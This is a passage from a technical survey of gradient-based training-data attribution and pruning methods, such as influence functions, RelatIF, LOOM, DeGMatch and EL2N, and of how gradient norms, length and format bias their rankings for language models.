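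Influence estimates are less reliable for deep networks than for simple models. The derivation assumes that the loss is convex and that training has converged, and usually neither is true of deep networks. Users also add a constant to the Hessian's diagonal to make it invertible, but they rarely have correct values to tune the constant against. According to the survey, Basu and colleagues found that a network's width, depth, starting weights and weight decay, and the choice of test example, can all worsen the estimates' agreement with leave-one-out effects.

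Bae and colleagues, also cited there, argue that much of this error comes from comparing influence functions with the wrong quantity. The estimates are closer to the effect of removing an example while keeping the model's predictions near their current values. This defence is more useful for explaining an existing model than for deciding which data to keep when training a new one from scratch.

For pruning, the effect of removing a group of examples matters more than the effect of removing one. Koh and colleagues found that summing the influence estimates of related examples tends to understate the effect of removing them together, although the sums rank groups well.

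### When the model saw the example

Influence functions give two identical training examples the same score, even if the model saw one at the start of training and the other at the end. Large language models often see each text only once, so the order can matter. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, therefore estimate a trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect, which Hara, Nitanda and Maehara had defined earlier. It is the rise in the final held-out loss if one step had left out the example and the rest of the run had used the same minibatches in the same order. For an example used at step t of a run that ends with weights at T,

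effect ≈ ηₜ · g_T(v)ᵀ · M · gₜ(s)

where M is the product of the matrices (I − ηₖHₖ) over all later steps k, I is the identity matrix and Hₖ is the Hessian for that step's minibatch. Each matrix describes how one later step changes the shift that the example caused. If each later step removes a fifth of that shift, as in the earlier example of fading effects, an example in the last step has nearly 90 times the effect of one with the same gradient 20 steps earlier. Along a flat direction, the timing makes no difference.

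Only the held-out gradient in the formula depends on the target. Wang and colleagues call the rest the data value embedding. Once they have stored it, measuring the effect on any new test example takes one dot product. In-Run Data Shapley, by contrast, needs either the held-out data before training starts or saved checkpoints to approximate the values afterwards.

The method requires a lot of storage and computation. An uncompressed embedding has one number per weight, so a model with 410 million weights needs about 1.6 gigabytes per training example. The method also needs every example's gradient and an estimate of the curvature at every step. Wang and colleagues report that, with compression and an approximation that builds the curvature from the gradients, it runs faster than the most efficient implementation of influence functions. It still takes far more computation than logging one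 number per example.

Under the same approximation, an example's embedding is its gradient, scaled by the learning rate, minus a contribution from every later example with a similar gradient. So an early text on quantum computing keeps its influence only if few later texts cover the subject.

Wang and colleagues measured average influence over a training run of Pythia-410M, an openly published language model. It was high very briefly at the start, low for a long stretch, and rose again towards the end. In a related experiment, they chose training batches by their similarity to held-out data. Doing this only in the two high-influence phases, less than half of the run, worked as well as doing it throughout. Doing it only in the first phase, under 4 per cent of the run, gave about half the benefit. An equal-weight average of gradient norms cannot reflect these differences in timing.

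### Long gradients in a dot product

A dot product still depends on the norm, so examples with large gradients can dominate influence rankings. The table compares three invented training examples with a held-out example whose gradient is (1, 0).

| Training example | Gradient | Norm | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier | (6, 8) | 10 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Typical | (0.96, 0.28) | 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
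| Already learned | (0.0048, 0.0014) | 0.005 | 0.0048 | 0.96 |

The outlier has the largest dot product, although its gradient is less aligned with the held-out gradient than the other two are. It would also have the largest dot product with a held-out gradient of (0, 1), and with many others.

*RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) used influence functions to find the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The 50,000 selections included only 4,869 different training images, so many test images shared the same "explanations". The model fitted these training images poorly on average, giving their labels a mean probability of 0.51.

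RelatIF corrects for this by dividing an example's influence by a measure of its overall effect on the model. One version divides by ‖H⁻¹g(s)‖, which is proportional to how far the weights would move without the example. The other divides by the square root of the example's estimated influence on itself. Both rank examples by a kind of cosine, so the length of an example's gradient no longer affects its rank. With RelatIF, the top-five lists contained about 26,400 different images, with an average probability of 0.93.

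The outliers had real effects and weren't only an error of estimation. For each of 100 handwritten test digits, Barshan and colleagues removed the training example that each method ranked highest and retrained a simple classifier. Removing the examples chosen by influence functions changed the weights and the training losses about ten times as much as removing those chosen by RelatIF. The effects of the examples chosen by influence functions were spread over many predictions.

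Hammoudeh and Lowd's renormalised influence divides every gradient by its length, which turns TracIn into a weighted sum of cosines. They designed it to trace attacks in which someone plants a group of similar examples in the training set. Like the 150 handwritten zeros, such examples soon have small gradients, even though together they control the prediction.

Both remedies lose information about the size of an effect. In the table, the typical example and the already learned one have the same cosine, although a step on the typical one lowers the held-out loss 200 times as much. The cosine is suitable for finding the training examples most closely related to a prediction, but it is a poor estimate of how much the loss would change if one of them were left out of training.

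### An example's own squared norm

The other examples in a minibatch can serve as held-out data. Chen, Luo and colleagues tested this in fine-tuning in *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (October 2026). At every step they drew 128 candidate examples and updated the model on 64 of them. Many earlier selection methods favour candidates whose gradients match the average gradient of the whole batch. That average includes the candidate's own gradient, so part of its score is its own squared gradient norm divided by the batch size.

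Suppose three of four candidates have the gradient (1, 0) and the fourth has (0, 4). The average gradient is (0.75, 1). If we score each candidate by its dot product with this average, the first three score 0.75 each and the fourth ranks first with a score of 4. That score comes entirely from the fourth candidate's own norm, because its gradient is orthogonal to the others. If we instead compare each candidate with the average of the other three, the first three score 0.67 each and the fourth scores zero.

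Chen and colleagues call their leave-one-out version LOOM. It also weights the selected examples and avoids near-duplicates. The table gives average performance over four runs, in per cent, on four tasks: general knowledge, science questions, school mathematics and programming.

| Examples used at each step | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| All 128 | 54.2 | 68.5 |
| Random 64 | 52.6 | 66.8 |
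| 64 with the largest gradient norms | 52.7 | 67.0 |
| 64 matched to the whole batch (GradMatch) | 53.7 | 68.1 |
| 64 chosen with held-out examples (GREATS) | 54.6 | 68.9 |
| 64 chosen by LOOM | 56.5 | 70.9 |

Choosing the largest norms was practically no better than choosing at random. When Chen and colleagues put each example's own squared norm back into LOOM's score on Llama and changed nothing else, the average fell from 56.53 to 53.74 points. The selected update was also further from a reference gradient computed on 4,096 held-out examples, with 1.38 times the error of the full batch, compared with 0.61 times for LOOM.

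The proposed explanation for this result treats each gradient as a shared signal plus its own noise. If two examples carry the same signal, the one with the longer gradient usually has more noise. In this model, the best half of a batch is better than the whole batch if its average signal-to-noise ratio is more than twice the harmonic mean for all the examples. With ratios of 9, 9, 1 and 1, the best half averages 9 and the harmonic mean is 1.8, so the best half is better. With ratios of 3, 3, 2 and 2, the best half averages 3 and the harmonic mean is 2.4, so the whole batch is better. In real batches, the best half's average was between two and six times the harmonic mean.

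LOOM also chose few wrong answers. Chen and colleagues replaced 20 per cent of the training responses with responses to other prompts. The mismatched examples made up 43.6 per cent of those chosen by highest loss, 27.5 per cent of those chosen by GradMatch and 3.6 per cent of those chosen by LOOM. LOOM added 5.4 per cent to the time for a training step, partly because the fine-tuning adjusted only a small set of added weights, whose gradients take up little space.

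The drawback is that leave-one-out scores, like norms, tend to rank rare examples with wrong ones, though at the bottom rather than the top. If nothing else in the batch resembles the sphynx, its score will be close to zero, much like that of an example with a random response. When Chen and colleagues pooled their four training sets, LOOM gave too little weight to the smallest, the mathematics problems, until they computed a separate comparison for each source. They also warn that the method could down-weight minority dialects and uncommon viewpoints.

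### Progress towards the final weights

The squared norm also counts against an example in a score for pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text. In August 2026, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, defined an example's influence as how much it moves the model towards the weights it has at the end of the run. If the current weights are w, the final weights are w* and an update moves the weights by u, the squared distance to w* falls by

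2u·(w* − w) − ‖u‖²

The first term raises an update's score for pointing towards the final weights, and the second lowers it for length. Suppose the current weights are at (0, 0) and the final weights are at (1, 0). An update of (0.5, 0) scores 0.75, and an update of (1, 0) scores 1, the maximum. An update of (3, 0) points in the right direction but overshoots so far that it scores −3. An update of (0.5, 1) scores −0.25 because its sideways movement outweighs its progress.

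To divide an update among the examples in a minibatch, Nishida and colleagues replace the penalty with the dot product of each example's update and the whole minibatch's update. If the examples' updates are orthogonal, this product equals the example's squared gradient norm times the squared learning rate. Apart from the learning-rate factor, TracIn's self-influence adds up the same quantity, but this score subtracts it. In that case, if two examples make equal progress towards the final weights, the one with the larger gradient norm gets the lower score.

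They applied the score to 18 training runs from the Pythia family, each with 154 saved checkpoints. The run they studied most closely trained a model with 1.4 billion weights. During most of the first half of that run, at most about 1 per cent of sampled texts moved the model away from its final weights, compared with 8 to 10 per cent near the end. They also sorted texts into five equal groups by how badly a fully trained larger model predicted them. By this measure, the hardest fifth was more useful than average only in the middle of training, when it accounted for about 25 per cent of the normalised influence. Early and late in training, it accounted for about 20 per cent, its proportional share.

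The score needs no held-out set, but it measures progress towards the final weights, whether or not those weights are good. A wrong fact that the finished model has memorised can get a positive score because learning it helped bring the weights to their final values. The calculation also assumes plain stochastic gradient descent, although these models were trained with Adam, and it uses saved checkpoints in place of the weights at each step. On the smallest model, the checkpoint estimates correlated with the exact values at 0.62 early in training, 0.81 in the middle and 0.95 late. The study didn't retrain any model without the low-scoring texts.

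### Deleting and rewriting influential examples

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (September 2026) tested whether influence functions find examples that are worth changing. They wanted language models to decline questions that have no reliable answer. They fine-tuned four models on 64,000 examples and used 300 unanswerable questions as the target. For each model, they took the 1,600 examples with the most positive estimated influence on that behaviour and the 1,600 with the most negative. Then they deleted a group, doubled its weight or rewrote its responses, and fine-tuned the original model again with the data in the same order.

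Deleting or reweighting the examples had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Changing the strength of the reweighting didn't help. Influence functions are supposed to predict the effects of these interventions, but the sign of an estimate was a poor guide to what removing the example would do.

Rewriting the selected responses worked much better. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions each model declined after Luo and colleagues replaced those responses with refusals.

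| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | Most positive rewritten | Most negative rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

On the smallest model, they also rewrote examples chosen in other ways, including by gradient norm, loss, plain dot product and cosine. Choosing examples by influence functions produced the largest lasting effect, while most of the alternatives stayed much closer to random selection. Ranking by the absolute value of the influence also worked well, so the advantage came more from finding examples related to the target than from knowing whether each one helped or harmed. A gradient norm contains no information about how an example relates to the target. The curvature correction mattered too, since the plain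 dot product, which omits it, did less well.

The rankings differed between models. OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B shared 41.5 per cent of their most positive examples, compared with the 2.5 per cent expected for two random groups of this size. But 12.5 to 15.2 per cent of the examples that Gemma ranked as most harmful were among the most helpful for the other models. An influence score describes an example's role for one model and one target, so its sign may change for another model.

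### Format and content

A gradient's direction can also reflect something other than what an example teaches. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (September 2026), Kim, Jung and colleagues separated the subject of a question from the format of its answer. They wrote questions from five benchmarks in seven formats, such as true or false, a choice of four letters, or structured computer text, and took 64 examples from each of the 35 resulting datasets. They then measured the average cosine between gradients from different datasets, corrected for how much the gradients varied within each dataset.

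Across eight models, datasets with the same kind of answer format had a corrected cosine of about 0.4, even when their questions came from different benchmarks. Datasets with the same questions but different kinds of answer format had a cosine near zero, as did datasets with nothing in common. The pattern held from early pretraining checkpoints to fully trained models.

Kim and colleagues found the same tendency in published selections by LESS, a method that chooses fine-tuning data by gradient cosine. For a multiple-choice target, LESS selected examples with letter answers at 3.7 times their share of the available data. The ratio was 2.4 for step-by-step answers when the target used them, and 1.9 for short answers when the target used those. Dividing gradients by their norms doesn't solve this problem, because LESS already does that.

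The finding weakens the claim that examples with high influence scores teach the same skill as the target. The selected data may still be useful, as Kim and colleagues note that examples in the target's format often improve benchmark scores. Their evidence covers only question-answering tasks, with a single format for longer structured answers. The finding doesn't favour the norm either, because the norm doesn't measure similarity in content or format. Anyone using gradient directions to select data can check whether they are selecting for format rather than skill by comparing the selection with a random one that has the same mix of formats.

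### Scoring without a target

The relevance of an influence ranking depends on its target. Nishida and colleagues computed TracIn-style scores for the same training texts against four held-out subjects and got substantially different rankings. When the target was literature or hobbies, scientific and technical texts were over-represented among the lowest scores early in training. When the target was science, scientific texts were over-represented among the highest scores. A general-purpose model has no single obvious target. A gradient norm doesn't require one, but only because it doesn't measure a training example's effect on other examples.

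Even a very small target can be useful. In the fine-tuning comparison, GREATS had only five held-out examples per task and scored 1.9 points higher than gradient-norm selection on both models. When the training data resemble the cases the model will face, it is usually easy to set aside a few training examples as the target. Without a held-out set, LOOM's comparison with the rest of the batch and Nishida and colleagues' comparison with the final weights still give signed scores.

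A norm is the only option when nothing else about the gradient is available. A past training run may have left a log of gradient norms but no checkpoints, and a gradient's direction can't be recovered from its norm. Data owners may also be willing to share one number per example but not gradients or predictions.

The norm also remains useful for examples that resemble nothing else. If neither the held-out set nor the rest of the minibatch contains a sphynx, the training sphynx will tend to score near zero in every comparison, while its gradient norm stays high. The norm can then flag the photograph for someone who can check its label.

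## Does the score carry over to language models?

The averaged gradient-norm score carries over only partly to language models. When a model is fine-tuned to sort texts into a few classes, the score works much as it does for images. In pretraining, a model may see each text only once or twice, so there are very few norms to average. Texts also differ in length, and the norm can rise or fall with length depending on how the loss is defined.

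### Texts seen only once

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained a model with 8 billion weights for two epochs on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages, so a passage's averaged score would be the mean of two norms, one from each epoch. Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *When Less is More*, trained models with 1.5 billion weights on 7.6 billion tokens, the size of their full dataset. Without pruning, the model would see each text once, and the text would have a single norm.

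A single gradient norm is measured before the model has trained on the text, so it can't show how long the model takes to learn that text. In the earlier five-epoch example, the mislabelled and easy items had the same error in the first epoch, and their errors differed only in later epochs.

Norms from different points in the run aren't comparable either. Suppose the typical norm falls from 10 at the start of training to 1 at the end. An easy text near the start might have a norm of 8, and a difficult one near the end a norm of 2. Dividing each by the typical norm at that point gives 0.8 and 2, which correctly ranks the difficult text higher. But this doesn't correct for what the model has already been trained on. The first text on a subject tends to have a larger norm than an equally good text that comes after a hundred similar ones.

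The alternative is to score every text with the same fixed model, as Marion and colleagues did with other scores. This takes a separate pass over the data, and the scores depend on which model is used. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model learns common facts early, so passages about them have small gradients at the final checkpoint.

### The effect of length

A text's loss is built from the losses on its tokens, either by adding them up or by averaging them. Suppose a text has T tokens whose gradients are orthogonal and each have norm 1. Then

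norm with summed loss = √T
norm with mean loss = √T / T = 1/√T

For 100 tokens, the two norms are 10 and 0.1. A one-token text has a norm of 1 under both conventions, so the longer text ranks first under one and last under the other, although the model fits every token equally well.

Real token gradients are rarely exactly orthogonal. If the average cosine between them is c, the squared norm with summed loss is T + T(T − 1)c, and the norm with mean loss is again smaller by a factor of T.

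| Tokens | Summed loss, c = 0 | Mean loss, c = 0 | Summed loss, c = 0.1 | Mean loss, c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 33 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 3,164 | 0.32 |

In long texts, even a small shared direction makes the norm grow almost in proportion to length if the loss is summed, or level off at √c if the loss is averaged.

Pretraining often avoids the problem by using pieces of equal length. Marion and colleagues joined their documents end to end and cut the result every 2,048 tokens. Differences in length then don't affect the scores, but a single score may cover parts of unrelated documents.

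Fine-tuning examples usually vary in length. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) describes two gradient scores for reasoning traces, the step-by-step solutions that a student model learns to imitate. G-Norm is a gradient norm with a correction meant to remove a bias towards longer traces. GRACE rescales gradients by the logarithm of the response length because norms tend to shrink in longer responses.

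### Dividing by the norm

Two influence methods showed opposite forms of this bias. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) selects data for instruction tuning, which trains a language model to follow requests. It averages the loss over the tokens of each response, and longer responses turned out to have smaller gradient norms. Ranking by dot products therefore strongly favoured short responses, and models trained on them did markedly worse. LESS uses cosine similarity instead, which removes the norm from the score.

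TrackStar, a method by Chang and colleagues, looks for the training passages behind a language model's answer to a factual question. It adds up the gradients of a passage's tokens, so long passages tend to have large gradient norms. TrackStar then divides each gradient by its norm. Without this normalisation, it often retrieved long, irrelevant passages.

Chang and colleagues tested the retrieved passages by training the finished model for one more step on each of the top ten separately and measuring how much the probability of the correct answer rose. When they searched all of C4 with dot products, the average rise was 0.04 percentage points. When they changed only the dot products to cosines, it was 1.95. So including the norm made the ranking worse at finding passages that affected the answer, as well as at finding relevant ones. They call this somewhat surprising, since passages with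 large gradients might be expected to have large effects on everything, and conclude that normalisation reduces noise.

Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) still use cosines in *Influcoder*. They trained a small model to imitate influence rankings, and based those rankings on the cosine so that examples with large gradients would not get too much weight.

### Fine-tuning BERT

*BERT on a Data Diet* (2022) was the first paper to test GraNd and EL2N on text. It used BERT, a language model often fine-tuned for classification, on two tasks: sorting news stories by topic (AG News) and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (MNLI).

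Paul and colleagues started from random weights, but BERT's weights come from pretraining. Only the new classifier layer on top starts at random, so the study computed GraNd for that layer alone. In a single run, this version of GraNd equals EL2N multiplied by the norm of the layer's input vector.

Scores from the first steps of fine-tuning were unreliable, and pruning with them could be worse than pruning at random. On MNLI, the highest-scoring examples at that stage were spread very unevenly across the three classes. The study recommends fine-tuning for at least one full epoch (3,750 steps on AG News and 12,272 on MNLI) before scoring.

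On AG News, keeping the highest-scoring examples beat random selection even when only a small share of the data remained. On MNLI, it did worse than random selection until the subset reached about 60 per cent of the data. It beat random selection on both tasks when at least 70 per cent was kept.

As with images, the very top of the ranking contained many errors. One AG News story about gunmen kidnapping a television producer had the label "Sports" and an EL2N of 1.413, just below the maximum of 1.414. The study therefore kept the top 70 per cent of examples, minus the few per cent with the highest scores. Training on the remaining 66 per cent of MNLI gave higher accuracy than training on the full dataset, while the remaining 67 per cent of AG News gave about the same accuracy.

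Pretrained language models may need fewer scoring runs. EL2N scores from one run had an average rank correlation of 0.93 with the mean scores from five runs. That figure is somewhat inflated because each run is included in the mean, but the shared pretrained weights probably make the runs more alike.

### Pruning pretraining text

Marion and colleagues tested whether such scores could also prune pretraining data. For a text of T tokens, they defined EL2N as the average error over the tokens:

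EL2N(text) = (1/T) · Σₜ ‖pₜ − yₜ‖

This score averages the norms of the token gradients instead of taking the norm of their average, so it doesn't shrink as the text gets longer. In the example with orthogonal token gradients, the score is 1 for any T. But it also doesn't reflect cancellation between token gradients, so it isn't a close substitute for the gradient norm of the whole text.

"When Less Is More: Investigating Data Pruning for Pretraining LLMs at Scale" compared EL2N with perplexity and a memorization score. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so it is high for text that the model predicts badly. The memorization score is the share of the next 32 tokens that a model reproduces exactly after reading 32 tokens of a text. It is unrelated to Feldman and Zhang's leave-one-out memorization score.

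Marion and colleagues used web pages from Common Crawl that had already been filtered for repetitive and toxic text. For each score, they kept the lowest, middle or highest part of the ranking, ranging from 10 to 70 per cent of the data, and trained new models with 124 million weights. They measured perplexity on held-out web text. All models trained for the same number of steps, so those with less data saw each text more often.

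Keeping the middle of the ranking worked best for EL2N. The best EL2N subset held half the data, but no EL2N subset matched training on the full dataset. The memorization score didn't beat the full dataset either. Perplexity did. Compared with training on everything, keeping the middle half by perplexity lowered held-out perplexity by 0.97 per cent, and keeping the middle 30 per cent lowered it by 0.80 per cent. The usual rule of keeping the highest scores therefore wasn't best for either EL2N or perplexity. Very predictable text presumably teaches the model little, and some of the least predictable text is noise.

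Marion and colleagues conclude that perplexity, a simple score, beat more complicated ones such as EL2N, but the scores came from very different models. The best perplexity ranking used a fully trained model with 52 billion weights, while the EL2N ranking used models with 124 million weights after only 1,000 steps. Some of perplexity's advantage may therefore come from the better model. The loss, unlike EL2N, also has no upper limit.

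The Pythia study also gives little support to keeping only the hardest text, since the hardest texts were especially useful only in the middle of training.

A forward pass can give a signed score for text as well. *For-Value* (Deng, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) pairs every token of a training example with every token of a held-out one. For each pair, it multiplies the dot product of the two tokens' prediction errors by the dot product of their last-layer inputs, then sums these products over all pairs. If the two examples are the same, the sum is the squared gradient norm of the last layer.

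One test measured how often the top-ranked training examples came from the same kind of task as the held-out example. On sentence-rewriting tasks with a small Qwen model, 99 per cent did, compared with 37 per cent when examples were ranked by plain gradient dot products. Long examples can still get large scores, because the score sums over token pairs without dividing by the number of pairs.

### Do better answers have smaller gradients?

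Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training*, found that better instruction data had smaller gradients, the opposite of what we would expect if a high norm marked useful data. They compared the gradients of the 200 best and 200 worst examples on each of four automatic measures of quality, including a model's rating of how helpful each response was and GPT-4o's rating of how difficult each instruction was.

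They measured gradients by the nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values. These values give the matrix's strength along separate directions. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. On WizardLM, a set of machine-written instructions, the better group had the smaller nuclear norm under all four quality measures. For example, when helpfulness ratings defined the groups, the norms in one type of attention matrix were 1.2 for the better group and 4.3 for the worse one.

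The gradients of the better examples were also spread over more directions, which suggests that the gap in Euclidean norm is even larger than the gap in nuclear norm. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 5 and a matrix with four singular values of 1 have nuclear norms of 5 and 4, but Euclidean norms of 5 and 2.

Reasoning data showed the same pattern more weakly. Hard mathematics problems from the s1.1 dataset had a norm of 1.0 in the same type of matrix, and easier ones from GSM8K had 1.3. In Magpie, an instruction dataset that its creators had already filtered, the examples rated most and least difficult both had a norm of 1.7. The norm may therefore separate poor examples from good ones but may not rank the good ones.

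Response length could explain part of these differences. Li and colleagues averaged the loss over tokens and chose the groups by quality score, without matching their lengths. If the better responses were longer, that could make their gradient norms smaller. It could also spread their gradients over more directions, because each token adds at most one direction to a layer's gradient. Li and colleagues also didn't test whether selecting data by these measures improves a model.

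A larger experiment suggests the opposite. In *DeGMatch*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) selected 10,000 reasoning traces from a pool of about 94,000 mathematics problems with checked answers, then used them to train a model with 7 billion weights. The table gives the average accuracy on eight mathematics tests. Their own method, also called DeGMatch, selects different traces for different tests, and the norm and length listed for it describe the traces chosen for AIME, a mathematics competition.

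| Selection | Typical gradient norm | Median length (tokens) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 31.5 | 4,974 | 55.0 |
| Highest loss | 42.2 | 11,786 | 57.9 |
| Longest | 42.3 | 13,940 | 58.7 |
| DeGMatch | 41.0 | 9,196 | 60.7 |

The three selections that beat random choice all had larger norms. But they also contained more training tokens, and none of the methods selected examples by the full gradient norm alone, so the table doesn't show that large gradients caused the improvement. It does rule out a general rule that better data have smaller gradients.

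The difference between the two studies probably comes from the data. In a mixed set of instructions, a large gradient may indicate a confused request or a poor answer. When every answer has been checked, a large gradient more often indicates a long or difficult solution.

### Magnitude once direction is known

Lee and colleagues also averaged the loss over tokens, yet the long traces had larger gradients, the reverse of what the calculation with orthogonal tokens predicts. One reason is that the gradients of long traces share a common direction. For traces with a median of 4,826 tokens, the average gradient's direction accounted for 44 per cent of the squared gradient length, compared with 1.6 per cent for ordinary instruction data with a median of 33 tokens. A shared direction would only stop the norm from shrinking, but the longest traces also had a higher loss per token, which could explain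 why it grew.

The shared direction also means that dividing by the norm doesn't remove the effect of length. When Lee and colleagues ranked traces by their cosine similarity with 50 AIME solutions, the score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with length. They then replaced the AIME solutions with unrelated traces of similar length and loss, and the new ranking had a correlation of 0.86 with the original one.

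DeGMatch therefore subtracts the average gradient and removes the 50 directions along which the candidates vary most. It then gives each trace the score

score = d · m

Here d is the average cosine between the trace's gradient and the five most similar target gradients, and m is the length of the trace's gradient after projection onto the span of the target gradients. In the earlier two-weight example, where the held-out gradient is (1, 0), the training gradients (2, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 2) have equal norms. Their values of m are 2, 2 and 0, so m filters out the third example, which is irrelevant. The sign of d distinguishes the other two, since it is positive for the helpful example and negative for the harmful one.

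Lee and colleagues tested what m adds by changing its role in the score and selecting 3,000 traces with each version. The accuracies are averages over the AIME tests from 2024 to 2026, and T is a trace's length in tokens.

| Score | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| d (direction only) | 34.40 |
| d · √m | 33.53 |
| d · m | 34.83 |
| d · m² | 34.60 |
| d · m / √T | 32.10 |
| d · m with the length trend removed | 34.63 |

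The magnitude m had a rank correlation of 0.85 with trace length. Removing the length trend reduced the correlation to 0.08 but lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. Lee and colleagues conclude that the benefit of m doesn't come only from choosing longer traces.

Adding m to the direction score raised accuracy by 0.43 points, which is weak evidence that magnitude carries information once direction is known. Lee and colleagues put the sampling error of a single AIME result at 0.8 to 1.2 points, so the difference between two three-test averages has a standard error of about 0.7 to 1 point, larger than the gain.

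The last two rows of the table suggest that the total noise is larger still. The last row removes the length trend, which amounts to dividing by T to the power 0.54, and the row above divides by T to the power 0.5. For two traces whose lengths differ by a factor of four, these corrections differ by only 6 per cent, so they should select nearly the same traces. Yet the resulting accuracies differ by 2.5 points, about six times the gain from adding m. Each selection was trained with only one random seed, and repeating the comparison with several would show whether the gain from adding m is real.
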